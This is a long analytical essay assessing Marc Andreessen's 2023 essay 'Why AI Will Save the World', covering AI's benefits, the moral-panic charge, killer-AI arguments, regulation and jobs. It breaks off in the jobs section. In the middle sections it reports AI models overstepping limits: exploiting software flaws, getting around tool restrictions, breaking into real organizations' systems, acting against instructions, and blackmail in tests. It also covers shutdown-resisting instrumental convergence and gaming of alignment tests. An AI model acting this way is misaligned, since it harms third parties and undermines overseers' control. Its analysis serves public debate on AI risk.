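# Marc Andreessen's "Why AI Will Save the World": the arguments and how they have held up

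## The case that AI improves everything, and the charge of moral panic

The American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published the essay *Why AI Will Save the World* on 6 June 2023 on the website of his firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). In nearly 7,000 words, he argues that artificial intelligence can improve almost everything people care about, and that most of the fear of it is a moral panic, meaning public alarm out of proportion to the threat.

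Andreessen trained as an engineer. At the University of Illinois he co-created Mosaic, the web browser that became the foundation of Netscape, and he later co-founded the venture capital firm a16z. TIME reported in 2023 that a16z had backed 18 AI startups in 2022 and at least ten more in 2023, and that its investments, worth hundreds of millions of dollars, included OpenAI and the chatbot company Character.AI. The firm therefore stood to gain if governments left AI alone, though that doesn't make his argument wrong.

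The essay responded to warnings published that spring. On 22 March an open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. The letter has drawn 31,810 signatures. In May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a US Senate subcommittee for licensing and testing requirements before the release of AI models, and for a new regulatory agency, according to DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony*. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories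 included Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

Andreessen published the essay a week later. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI and How You Change the World*, he told the technology analyst Ben Thompson that he did so because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington and Brussels, and he felt he could not leave the demands for new laws unanswered.

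The essay takes up its matter in this order:

1. what AI is, and why it can make everything better
2. why people panic about new technologies
3. the "Baptists and bootleggers" (sincere reformers and their self-interested allies) who campaign for regulation
4. five risks in turn: AI will kill everyone, ruin society with harmful output, take all the jobs, cause crippling inequality, or help bad people do bad things
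5. the danger that China wins the race to build AI
6. a plan for companies, open-source developers and governments
7. a tribute to the engineers

Of the five risks Andreessen accepts only misuse by bad people.

### The argument from intelligence

The positive case comes early in Andreessen's essay and it is short. Set out as premises, it goes like this:

1. More intelligent people do better in almost every domain of life.
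2. Human intelligence, applied over thousands of years, built civilization.
3. AI augments human intelligence.
4. So AI can make all the outcomes of intelligence much better.

"Why AI Will Save the World" predicts that every child will have an infinitely patient and knowledgeable tutor, and every adult an assistant who is also a coach, adviser and therapist. Scientists, artists, doctors and leaders of all kinds, from chief executives to athletic coaches, will have AI collaborators. Andreessen suspects that helping leaders may matter most, because one leader's better decisions affect so many other people. He also predicts more discoveries and medicines, a golden age for the arts, higher productivity and wages, and less deadly wars. In the Stratechery interview he said AI will "effectively make everybody smarter".

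Andreessen's premise about individuals is mostly right in direction but overstated in strength. He calls it the most validated core conclusion of social science and lists eighteen outcomes, including income and life satisfaction. Tarmo Strenze's meta-analysis of longitudinal studies, *Intelligence and Socioeconomic Success* (2007), found that measured intelligence has a correlation of about 0.56 with later educational attainment, but only about 0.2 with income. Squaring these correlations shows that intelligence is associated with roughly 31% of the variation in schooling and about 4% of the variation in income. For job performance, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter's 1998 review reported a correlation of 0.51, which personnel psychologists repeated for two decades. Paul Sackett and colleagues (2022) concluded that earlier researchers had overcorrected their data, and lowered the estimate to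 0.31.

These are also correlations, but Andreessen writes that intelligence "makes" outcomes better. Some of the causation runs the other way. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob (2018) pooled studies of more than 600,000 people and found that each additional year of schooling raises IQ by roughly one to five points.

Even if the causal claim is entirely true of individuals, it doesn't follow that giving everyone a clever tool gives each of them the gain that one person would get alone. Suppose a university admits the top 100 scorers from 1,000 applicants. An extra fifteen points would get one borderline applicant in, but if everyone scored fifteen points higher, the same 100 people would get in as before. Part of the benefit of intelligence in the studies comes from ranking above other people, and a tool that everyone owns cannot raise everyone's rank.

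Many goods are not like that. A vaccine protects the second million people as well as it protected the first. For these goods Andreessen can rely on his premise about civilization, which is the better of the two, though the number he attaches to it is odd. He says that intelligence has made people's standard of living roughly 10,000 times higher than it was 4,000 years ago. Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar who annotated the essay line by line and dislikes nearly all of it, calls this "absolutely true". It cannot be true of income per person, because a subsistence farmer living on a dollar a day, made 10,000 times richer, would have more than $3.6 million a year. The figure is closer to the growth of total world output, most of which comes from population growth.

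The premise holds even with a smaller number. But people four thousand years ago probably had brains much like ours. The stock of writing, tools, institutions and recorded knowledge is what has grown since. This history supports Andreessen's case better than his own version does, because AI adds to that stock and can help without anyone becoming innately smarter. It also leaves open how much of the benefit depends on the institutions around the tool.

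### Tutors, diagnoses and theorems

Researchers can test whether AI augments its user's intelligence, and tutoring is the natural place to start. For *Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran a field experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. A teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, the pupils practised it, and then they sat an exam without help. During practice, one group had only their books and notes, another had a plain chat interface to GPT-4, and a third had a tutoring version that teachers had helped design to offer hints and withhold answers.

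Both kinds of AI help raised scores during practice, by 48% for the plain version and 127% for the tutor. On the exam, the pupils who had practised with plain GPT-4 did 17% worse than those who had never had it, and did not notice that they had done worse. The tutoring version largely removed the harm, but its users did no better than the pupils with books.

So the tool improved these pupils' work but not their own ability. *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning*, by Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues (2025), reports a better result from a randomized trial with 194 physics undergraduates at Harvard. Each student learned one topic from an AI tutor at home and another in a class built around group problem-solving, which is already a stronger method than lecturing. The median gain with the AI tutor was more than double the gain in class, and students typically spent less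 time on it. The trial covered two lessons, with a test straight after each, and the instructors had written step-by-step solutions into the tutor to keep it accurate.

The two experiments support a narrower claim than Andreessen's prediction. A tutor that makes students do the thinking can beat good teaching, at least in the short run, but an assistant that gives them the answer can leave them worse off. Models have improved enormously since the experiments, but stronger models are also better at giving answers, so progress alone does not fix the problem. Someone has to design tutors that make students think, and students have to use them instead of assistants that do their homework.

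In a study Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026, its system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests as they went. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI reached the right diagnosis 83% of the time, against 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. The second comparison matters more for ordinary patients, and the gap is still large. The study measured diagnosis, but patients get healthier only if someone acts on the diagnosis and a treatment exists.

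Andreessen's claim that medical chatbots already show more empathy than doctors goes back to weaker evidence. John Ayers and colleagues (2023) took 195 questions from a public Reddit forum and asked health professionals to compare doctors' replies with ChatGPT's. The raters judged 45% of the chatbot's answers empathetic, compared with about 5% of the doctors'. The doctors were volunteers typing short replies to strangers, so the study provides little evidence about how doctors treat patients in person.

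In mathematics, Andreessen's optimism looks, if anything, restrained. *Quantifying the Mathocalypse*, an analysis by the LessWrong writer djbinder, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the six months to early December 2026, during a wave of AI results. That is more than the total from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. Andreessen promised every scientist an assistant that would greatly expand what they could achieve, and by this count that expansion has happened in mathematics. But mathematics is an unusually favourable field. A proof needs no clinical trial or factory, and anyone with the training or a proof-checking program can check it. A new drug or energy source has to go through slower stages, where intelligence may not be the limiting factor.

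Andreessen sometimes claims less than he does in the essay. In the Stratechery interview, he said he shares what the economist Thomas Sowell calls the constrained vision, which distrusts any promise to remake society. Thompson pointed out that he sounded quite unconstrained about the benefits of AI. Andreessen replied that he meant benefits arriving a step at a time, and borrowed a book title, *Slouching Towards Utopia*, to describe the pace. Gradual progress is easier to defend than the essay's talk of curing all diseases and achieving interstellar travel, but it also gives less reason to develop AI quickly.

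### Bad aims, and the case of war

Another objection is that even if AI augments intelligence, people can use that intelligence to do harm. Commenting on the premise about civilization, Jacobs remarks that anyone can make a thing look splendid by listing its successes and leaving out its failures. Physics and chemistry gave people medicines and electric power, but also the means to destroy cities. If AI amplifies whatever people do with their intelligence, it also amplifies their capacity for destruction. Gideon Lichfield raised the same objection in *WIRED*.

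Andreessen accepts that AI will help bad people do bad things. He lists this as his fifth risk and answers it with law enforcement and defensive uses of AI. But his premises about intelligence therefore do not establish that AI makes everything better. He also needs to show that the good uses will outweigh the bad ones, and this does not follow from those premises, because intelligence is useful for both.

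This objection is strongest in the case of war. Andreessen argues that every war is full of terrible decisions, made by limited leaders under pressure and with poor information, and that AI advisers will save lives by improving those decisions. This assumes that most deaths in war result from mistakes. Jacobs replies that nations at war often want to kill a great many people, and that a better adviser would help them do it. Some wartime deaths do come from errors, such as a misidentified target or a hopeless assault, but others are the purpose of the operation. Good advice should reduce deaths from error and may well increase the intended ones, and Andreessen gives no figures on which effect is larger.

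Andreessen could make a stronger case than he does. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argues that because fighting harms both sides, there is usually some bargain both would prefer to war. One reason they miss it is that each misjudges the other's strength or resolve. If AI gave both sides a truer picture, some wars might never start. But Fearon also points out that governments have reasons to bluff about their strength, and an AI adviser would help them bluff too. He adds that some wars begin because neither side can trust the other to keep a bargain later, a problem that even two perfectly informed and highly intelligent governments would have.

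### What makes an alarm a panic

Andreessen attributes the fear of AI to a moral panic. He writes that every new technology that matters, from electric lighting to the Internet, has set off such a panic, which he defines as a "social contagion" that convinces people the technology will destroy the world or society.

The term "moral panic" has an older and more careful use in sociology. Stanley Cohen made it famous in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), a study of how Britain reacted to scuffles between two youth groups, the Mods and the Rockers, in seaside towns in the 1960s. Cohen describes a moral panic as a episode in which a person, group or event comes to be seen as a threat to society's values, and the mass media present it in a stylized and exaggerated way. Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda developed this into five criteria in *Moral Panics* (1994): heightened concern, hostility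 towards a culprit, wide agreement that the threat is real, disproportion between the concern and the danger, and volatility, meaning that the panic starts suddenly and then subsides.

Some of these marks fit the spring of 2023. Concern was certainly high. The Center for AI Safety cited a poll in which 61% of Americans said AI threatens humanity's future. Volatility fits less well. The pause letter drew 31,810 signatures, far fewer than the 134,015 that the Future of Life Institute lists for its September 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Signatures are a crude measure of public feeling, but these totals do not suggest that the fear rose suddenly and then faded.

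But a reaction is only a moral panic if it is disproportionate; otherwise it is concern. Calling it disproportionate requires a standard for a proportionate one. In 1986 the sociologist P. A. J. Waddington argued that Cohen's followers had no such standard when they called the British reaction to mugging excessive. Similarly, the open letters about AI were hysterical if the chance of catastrophe is one in a billion but mild if it is one in ten, and observing that people are frightened does not tell us which estimate is closer to the truth.

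Andreessen partly recognizes this. He concedes that new technologies have often led to bad outcomes, and that the existence of a panic does not show "there is nothing to be concerned about". His independent estimate of the danger comes later in the essay and rests on the claim that AI has no goals. If that claim holds, the fear of killer AI is out of proportion and can fairly be called a moral panic, but otherwise the charge is unsupported. Andreessen therefore makes the charge before giving the argument it depends on.

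Andreessen also gave Thompson a separate test, saying he could tell this was hysteria because the people freaking out about AI "never even bothered" to make the positive case. That is not true of the documents he was answering. The Future of Life Institute letter says humanity "can enjoy a flourishing future with AI". Altman, as DW reported, told the senators that AI could improve nearly every aspect of life and might one day help cure cancer.

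### An archive of false alarms

Andreessen relies for his history on the Pessimists Archive, a project that collects old warnings about new technologies, many of them from newspapers. The archive shows that many people have been loudly and confidently wrong about new inventions, but it cannot show how often such warnings are wrong. Jacobs asks whether anyone has ever correctly predicted a bad outcome from a technology and, if so, where those people are in the archive.

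Warnings about other technologies have proved correct. In 1925 the physician Alice Hamilton and the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that leaded petrol would poison the public, and it did for decades. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer. Governments eventually restricted the gases. When people heed a warning, it tends to look like a false alarm afterwards because the predicted disaster never fully happens.

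Andreessen himself told Thompson that he thinks a16z was the first American company to take COVID seriously, and that news outlets called the firm xenophobic when it put up signs asking visitors not to shake hands. In that story, the hysterical people were the ones who dismissed an early alarm that turned out to be right.

The archive also could never include a correct warning of human extinction, because nobody would be left to record it. Other warnings are still unresolved. Andreessen says that the present panic is not even AI's first, and links to the archive's piece on Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics. Wiener cautioned in 1960 that people should make very sure they really want the purpose they build into a machine. Counting him among the failed alarmists assumes that the danger has passed.

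Suppose we set all this aside and grant Andreessen that 19 of the last 20 alarms about technology were false. If the next alarm is like the others, it has a 5% chance of being right. Even if all 20 had been false, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way of estimating a probability from a short run of cases, would still give the next alarm a 1 in 22 chance of being right, or about 4.5%.

The importance of a 5% chance depends on the size of the harm. The expected loss is 50 lives if a machine might kill 1,000 people, but 400 million if all 8 billion people alive might die. In the second case, a precaution that removed only a hundredth of the risk would save 4 million lives in expectation. People insure their houses against fires that are far less likely than 5%.

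Andreessen has a decent reply to this calculation. Hardly any of the old alarms were about extinction, so a record that includes scares over bicycles and radio may badly overstate the chance that an extinction alarm is right. Precaution can also do harm. If AI can find new medicines, delaying it kills people. And if the imagined harm is large enough, any probability can look alarming, even when the story behind it is silly. These are fair points. At a probability of one in a billion, the expected loss falls to eight lives, and few would slow a major technology for that. But each point depends on how likely this particular danger is or how much would be lost by guarding against it, and a list of earlier scares can't establish either.

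Andreessen still holds the essay's position. On 5 January 2026 his firm reissued its podcast on the essay, first published in June 2023, and a16z's *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023) still presents fears of existential catastrophe as misplaced. His view of the technology has changed more. That spring he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that AI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as the ability to match people across most intellectual tasks. Hale (2026) quoted him in a TechRadar headline as saying, "We crossed that about 3 months ago". But AGI is a vague term. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it a "gray, fuzzy thing" in September when he welcomed reporters to the "AGI era", and Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, concluded that it had become a marketing term.

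Still, the remark is in tension with the argument from history. In 2023 Andreessen introduced AI as "a computer program like any other", and this likeness let him group the fear of it with earlier fears of cars and electric light. a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America* (2026) still describes AI as a layer of "cognitive augmentation" in its summary of the Rogan interview. A machine that matches people at most intellectual work would make the promised benefits easier to believe, but it would also be unlike anything in the Pessimists Archive, so the record of past alarms would be a poor guide to this one.

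## Killer AI, "math and code", and the motives of those who warn

The charge of moral panic depends on Andreessen's answer to the first of his five risks, that AI will kill everyone. Andreessen calls this idea "a profound category error". A category error is the mistake of ascribing to a thing a property that things of its kind cannot have, as when someone asks what the number seven weighs. His argument takes two short paragraphs. Set out as premises, it goes like this:

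1. To decide to kill people, a thing must have wants or goals.
2. Wants and goals belong to living things, which evolution has shaped to fight for survival.
3. AI is not alive. It is "math – code – computers", which people build, own, use and control.
4. So AI cannot decide to kill people.

If this argument works, it settles the question without anyone testing a model, and no improvement in AI will change the answer, because in Andreessen's view AI will no more come alive than a toaster will.

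Gideon Lichfield, who objected to much else in the essay, accepted this part in *WIRED*. Christoph Janz rejected it, although he invests in AI startups and agrees with every benefit Andreessen lists. In Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, he criticized the sentence about AI not being alive for compressing "questionable assumptions and illogical conclusions". The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also rejected the argument, in *Contra Marc Andreessen on AI* (2023), as did the writer Sam Harris, who debated Andreessen on the podcast *Making Sense* that June. Alan Jacobs sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, but still thinks Andreessen gives no rational response to people who do.

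### Wanting and aiming

The argument depends on what "goal" means. It can mean a felt desire, or it can mean goal-directed behaviour, which adjusts to obstacles to reach a particular outcome, whether or not anything is felt. A chess program presumably feels nothing about winning, but if you block its attack on one side of the board, it will find a way through on the other. A homing missile likewise changes course to follow an aircraft without feeling any hatred for it.

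No single meaning of "goals" makes both premises true. If goals are felt desires, the first premise is false of the danger people have in mind, because a machine can hunt someone down without feeling anything. The second is false if goals are patterns of behaviour, because chess programs have them and are not alive.

People who expect an AI catastrophe usually worry about how AI will behave. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) sets out the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's case for expecting superhuman AI to cause human extinction if developers build it with current methods. Its key premises are that AI will not stop at the human level, that superhuman AI will very likely show "goal-oriented behavior", that it will very likely have the wrong goals, and that this would be lethal. None of these premises requires the AI to be alive or conscious.

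Jacobs noticed that Andreessen changes his description of AI during the essay. Early on, Andreessen calls the AI tutor "infinitely compassionate" and says it offers a machine version of infinite love. A few pages later he says AI wants nothing, because it is only code. Andreessen could reply that he meant compassionate behaviour, with no feeling behind it. That is a reasonable way to talk about a chatbot, but others can then talk about hostile behaviour in the same way.

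Andreessen's description of AI as "math and code" is accurate, but it doesn't show that AI can't plan or kill. By the same reasoning, a brain couldn't plan because it is a mass of cells exchanging chemicals and electrical signals, and a nuclear bomb couldn't kill because it is some metal and explosive. Whether something can plan or kill depends on how its parts work together. Andreessen may mean that a program contains only what its programmers put there, which is roughly true of tax software but not of a large language model. Developers write a training procedure that adjusts billions of numbers until the model's outputs score well, and nobody writes the resulting behaviour line by line.

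People do build and own AI systems, but that doesn't guarantee they control them, just as a farmer can be gored by a bull he bred, owns and uses. Andreessen can't use human control as a premise, because it is the point in dispute.

### A machine without instincts

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun made a better argument that is close to Andreessen's. They pointed out that evolution gave animals a drive to survive and dominate, and that even an intelligent machine won't have such a drive unless its designers choose to give it one.

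The usual reply is the argument from instrumental convergence, which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro made in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It tries to show that a machine could come to act as if it had a survival instinct without anyone installing one:

1. Suppose an AI system has some aim, and picks whichever actions serve that aim best.
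2. A few things help with almost any aim: staying switched on, keeping the aim unchanged, and having more money, computers and materials.
3. So a system that plans well enough will tend to seek these things, even if nobody asked it to.
4. People can switch the system off, and they use resources that it could use.
5. So unless the aim gives enough weight to people's interests, a sufficiently powerful system has reason to push them aside.

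Bostrom's well-known example, which Point Nine repeats, is an AI that harms people without disliking them, because its goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It can't make paperclips while it is off, so it stops people from turning it off. More steel means more paperclips, so it acquires steel, then mines, and eventually any matter it can reach, including human bodies.

The first step is open to doubt. Most tasks have a natural end, and developers train their models to respect limits and to stop when asked. A model trained this way may never behave like a relentless maximizer. The last step also requires a system powerful enough to overcome human resistance, since a badly aimed system that people can unplug is only a nuisance. So instrumental convergence does not show that killer AI is likely. But if the steps are coherent, killer AI is not a category error, and judging the risk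 requires looking at how AI systems actually behave.

### Blocks, websites and break-ins

Tom Everitt and colleagues tried to measure this in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) by testing how fully a model uses its abilities towards a given goal. In a simulated world of blocks, they tested each model on the separate parts of a task, such as estimating a block's height from noisy measurements, and used the results to estimate how well it would do on the whole task if it used its abilities fully. Most models did worse than that, so they were not fully goal-directed. But each model's goal-directedness score was fairly consistent across tasks, and encouraging prompts changed it only moderately. On this evidence, goal-directedness comes in degrees, and language models had a fair amount of it by early 2025.

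Later models have acted on real computer systems. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which its model Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and accessed data protected by a token or a fee. Claude also used URL-shortening services to get around the limits of its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. Still, finding another way when a tool blocks the first fits the definition of goal-directed behaviour.

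More serious incidents occurred in cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of the 43 runs the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organizations. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, and the usual cyber safeguards were off.

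Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four more cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Their instructions wrongly said they were in a simulation without internet access. To check whether this excused the attacks, Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real. Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm was now more likely and attacked anyway. However, in all four incidents the models kept trying to solve the exercise they had been given, never hid the evidence, and sometimes tried to end the task.

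These models pursued other people's goals too hard and had no project of their own, so they are more like a very mild version of the paperclip maximizer than like the Terminator. Anthropic's alignment science blog also describes a different failure, in which a model acts on its own motivation against the user's instructions, for example to protect another model. In earlier test scenarios, Anthropic found that leading models took harmful actions, including blackmail, though it has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests.

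### Low risk, for another reason

None of this came close to killing everyone. Three researchers at METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning an AI system's failure to pursue what its developers and users intend. Their best guess in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was that the claim is correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

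Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company had the right to veto their review but removed nothing. A more critical review with better access might have reached a different answer in either direction.

Andreessen's conclusion that these models were not going to kill everyone therefore looks right for 2026. But his reason, that AI has no goals because it is not alive, would apply equally to every future model, while METR's reason applies only until the models become more capable. If METR's reason is the right one, the low risk in 2026 is not enough to conclude that models will be safe over the next thirty years.

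*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk from Anthropic's summer 2025 models at "very low, but not fully negligible". By the following August, the company had raised its rating from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's guide to the 186-page document. Someone can be relaxed about present models and worried about later ones without contradiction, as the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger is in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), which he adapted from an internal document.

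### What would count as evidence

Andreessen also calls the fear unscientific. He asks what the testable hypothesis is, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that the danger zone was near. These are good questions, and some of the people he criticizes concede much of this. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of losing control of AI "nascent". She writes that there is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether a good score on an alignment test means only that the model learned to game the test during training.

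A testable version of the worry might be that, as models become more capable, ordinary training will leave some of them with aims their developers did not intend, and that they will act on those aims despite attempts to stop them. The claim would gain support if stronger models more often evaded monitors, resisted correction or concealed what they had done, and if this behaviour survived training meant to remove it. The claim would lose support if the behaviour became rarer as capabilities grew, including in situations the models could not recognize as tests. Nobody can directly test whether a superhuman system would take over, but the risk can be studied indirectly, as engineers judge the risk of a reactor meltdown by testing the parts and studying near misses.

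Developers and evaluators now collect some of this evidence. METR (2026) plots incidents by how far an agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended and by how deceptive it was. After the break-ins, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for more cases. It found the same four and nothing else as bad, which is modest evidence against the worry, since the search could have found more. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company also runs a classifier that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test environment and alerts a human. However, one limitation of reassuring results, listed in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), is that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

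There have also been attempts to define in advance when AI becomes dangerous. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, since such a speed-up could leave people less time to catch problems. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic said that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. Reasonable people can still disagree about whether a model has crossed such a threshold. Andreessen names no observation that would change his mind.

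### Baptists, bootleggers and paid doomers

Andreessen calls his opponents unscientific and then questions their motives. He borrows his main idea from the economist Bruce Yandle, who in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) described the odd alliance behind laws that ban alcohol sales on Sundays. Baptists support such laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers because they can sell illegally while the shops are shut. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are people who sincerely believe that AI may destroy humanity, and the bootleggers are chief executives who want rules that keep competitors out. He adds that safety researchers "are paid to be doomers", so some of the Baptists are bootleggers too.

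Yandle's theory helps to explain which regulations pass and what form they take, but it doesn't help to determine whether the problem they address is real. In 1977 producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern United States joined environmentalists in supporting rules that pushed new power plants to install scrubbers, even plants that could have burned cleaner western coal. The rule was poorly designed, but sulphur dioxide did harm people's lungs.

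A researcher's financial motive should make us less willing to take their word for something, and it may explain why they study one danger and ignore another. Once the evidence is public, though, the salary is irrelevant. Cardiologists earn their living from heart disease, and we don't conclude that the disease is harmless. Jacobs followed one of the links that Andreessen cites as proof that people are paid to attack AI. It led to a Stanford project that had found many benefits in AI along with some causes for concern.

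The same test applies to Andreessen as an investor in AI. His financial interest is larger than any safety researcher's salary, and Jacobs complains that he never examines it. This interest is a good reason to check his claims about AI, but not to reject them. Janz has much the same interest and came to the opposite conclusion about the danger, so the interest doesn't predict the opinion very well.

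Andreessen suspects that the AI pioneers who express regret are boasting. He quotes the mathematician John von Neumann on Robert Oppenheimer's guilt about the atomic bomb: "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin." The example somewhat undermines his argument, because the bomb worked even if Oppenheimer was vain.

Andreessen's argument is stronger when he tells readers to watch what AI developers do and ignore what they say. Executives who warned of extinction while racing to build more powerful models did invite suspicion, although some may have believed that a less careful company would otherwise build them first. Their actions have since changed somewhat. Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic have reported slowing down part of their training to improve safety, which would be an expensive step if their warnings were only boasts.

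The last of these arguments is that "AI risk" has become an apocalyptic cult. Andreessen quotes Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism, the belief in a coming transformation of society after which all things will be changed, and inserts AI in square brackets. But his own essay also predicts a transformation of society, with the end of all diseases and "a material utopia". The definition also includes a devout group surviving into a purified world, which fits Andreessen's predictions better than warnings of human extinction.

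The comparison has some merit. People in a small community who read the same essays and work for the same few organizations can make each other overconfident, so agreement among fifty of them is weaker evidence than fifty independent opinions. Some have proposed extreme measures. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known of those who expect extinction, wrote in *TIME* in March 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. But that month's open letter called for a six-month pause, and many of the scientists who signed the extinction statement in May came from outside this community.

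### The cartel prediction

Part of Andreessen's argument from motive is a testable prediction. He says the bootleggers usually win through regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the firms it was meant to restrain. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which followed the financial crisis. He says the big banks took it over and are now "much, much larger".

JPMorgan Chase did roughly double its assets between 2008 and 2024, but Citigroup's grew by only about a fifth, less than inflation. Hardly anyone opened a new American bank in the years after the Dodd-Frank Act, which lends Andreessen's view some support. However, the Federal Reserve economists Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich (2016) estimated that low interest rates and a weak economy would have caused at least three-quarters of the drop in new banks without any new regulation. Dodd-Frank may have helped large banks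 somewhat, but it is not the "stunning example" he takes it for.

For AI, the prediction looked reasonable in May 2023, when Sam Altman asked senators for a licensing system. Two years later, he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous". The laws that states later passed do not require licences. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework and report their assessments of catastrophic risk. Smaller developers of such models have lighter duties, and most startups have none. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same revenue threshold. Large developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and a first violation can cost up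 to $1 million, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

These laws burden companies already in the market, not the newcomers a cartel would need to keep out. The large companies didn't all support the laws, either. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, but OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen's own firm both financed Leading the Future, a political group that chose Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor in the state assembly, as its first target.

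The reply is that regulation can favour incumbents even when it is aimed at them. If compliance costs $5 million a year, that is 1% of revenue for a company that has just reached $500 million, but 0.01% for one with $50 billion. Large customers may also demand the same paperwork from small suppliers, even when the law doesn't require it. But these costs are much smaller than the cost of training a leading model, which keeps out far more competitors than having to publish a safety framework does.

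Future laws could still fit Andreessen's prediction better. In October 2026 a draft federal bill from Anthropic leaked. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged it stronger than the rival Frontier Act in some ways and weaker in others, but not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Mowshowitz takes the danger from AI very seriously, and Anthropic says it does too. Andreessen's sincere "Baptists" can apparently recognize a provision that serves the "bootleggers" and still believe in the danger.

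## Job loss and inequality

Andreessen answers the fear of mass unemployment with standard economics, which makes this part of the essay easier to test than his claims about what machines want. He writes that people have feared machines since the mechanical loom. After two recent panics, over outsourcing in the 2000s and automation in the 2010s, the world still had more jobs at higher wages in late 2019 than ever before. He expects AI to set off the same chain of events on a larger scale:

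1. A new technology raises productivity, so businesses make more with less.
2. Competition lowers the prices of what they make.
3. Customers have money left over and spend it on other things.
4. Businesses hire people to make those things, including the people whom machines replaced.
5. Wages rise as well, because employers compete for workers and pay them according to their marginal productivity, the extra output that an employer gets from one more worker or hour of work.

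If the price of clothes halves, for example, a family that spent $200 a month on them has $100 left for restaurant meals, and restaurants hire cooks. Andreessen argues that people who expect mass unemployment overlook this because they assume an economy has a fixed amount of work to share between people and machines, a mistake known as the lump of labour fallacy.

The lump of labor fallacy is a real fallacy, and even Jacobs concedes that Andreessen is sometimes effective here. Jacobs adds that technology obviously destroys jobs, since hardly anyone tends a loom any more. Andreessen must mean that it also makes other jobs possible, and those may be less satisfying than the old ones.

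But rejecting the fallacy establishes only that there will be more work to do, not that people will do it. Americans moved far more goods and passengers in 1960 than in 1915, yet the number of horses and mules in the country fell from about 26 million to about 3 million, because engines did the new work as well as the old. Unlike horses, people can retrain, and so far they have always kept some abilities that machines lacked. Andreessen's fourth step assumes that machines will continue to lack some human abilities, which no law of economics guarantees.

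### When machines can do the new jobs too

Andreessen considers a technology that replaces "literally all existing human labor". He says productivity would soar, prices would drop to almost zero, and entrepreneurs would create new industries and employ as many people and AIs as they could. If AI then took those jobs too, the cycle would repeat and make everyone even richer.

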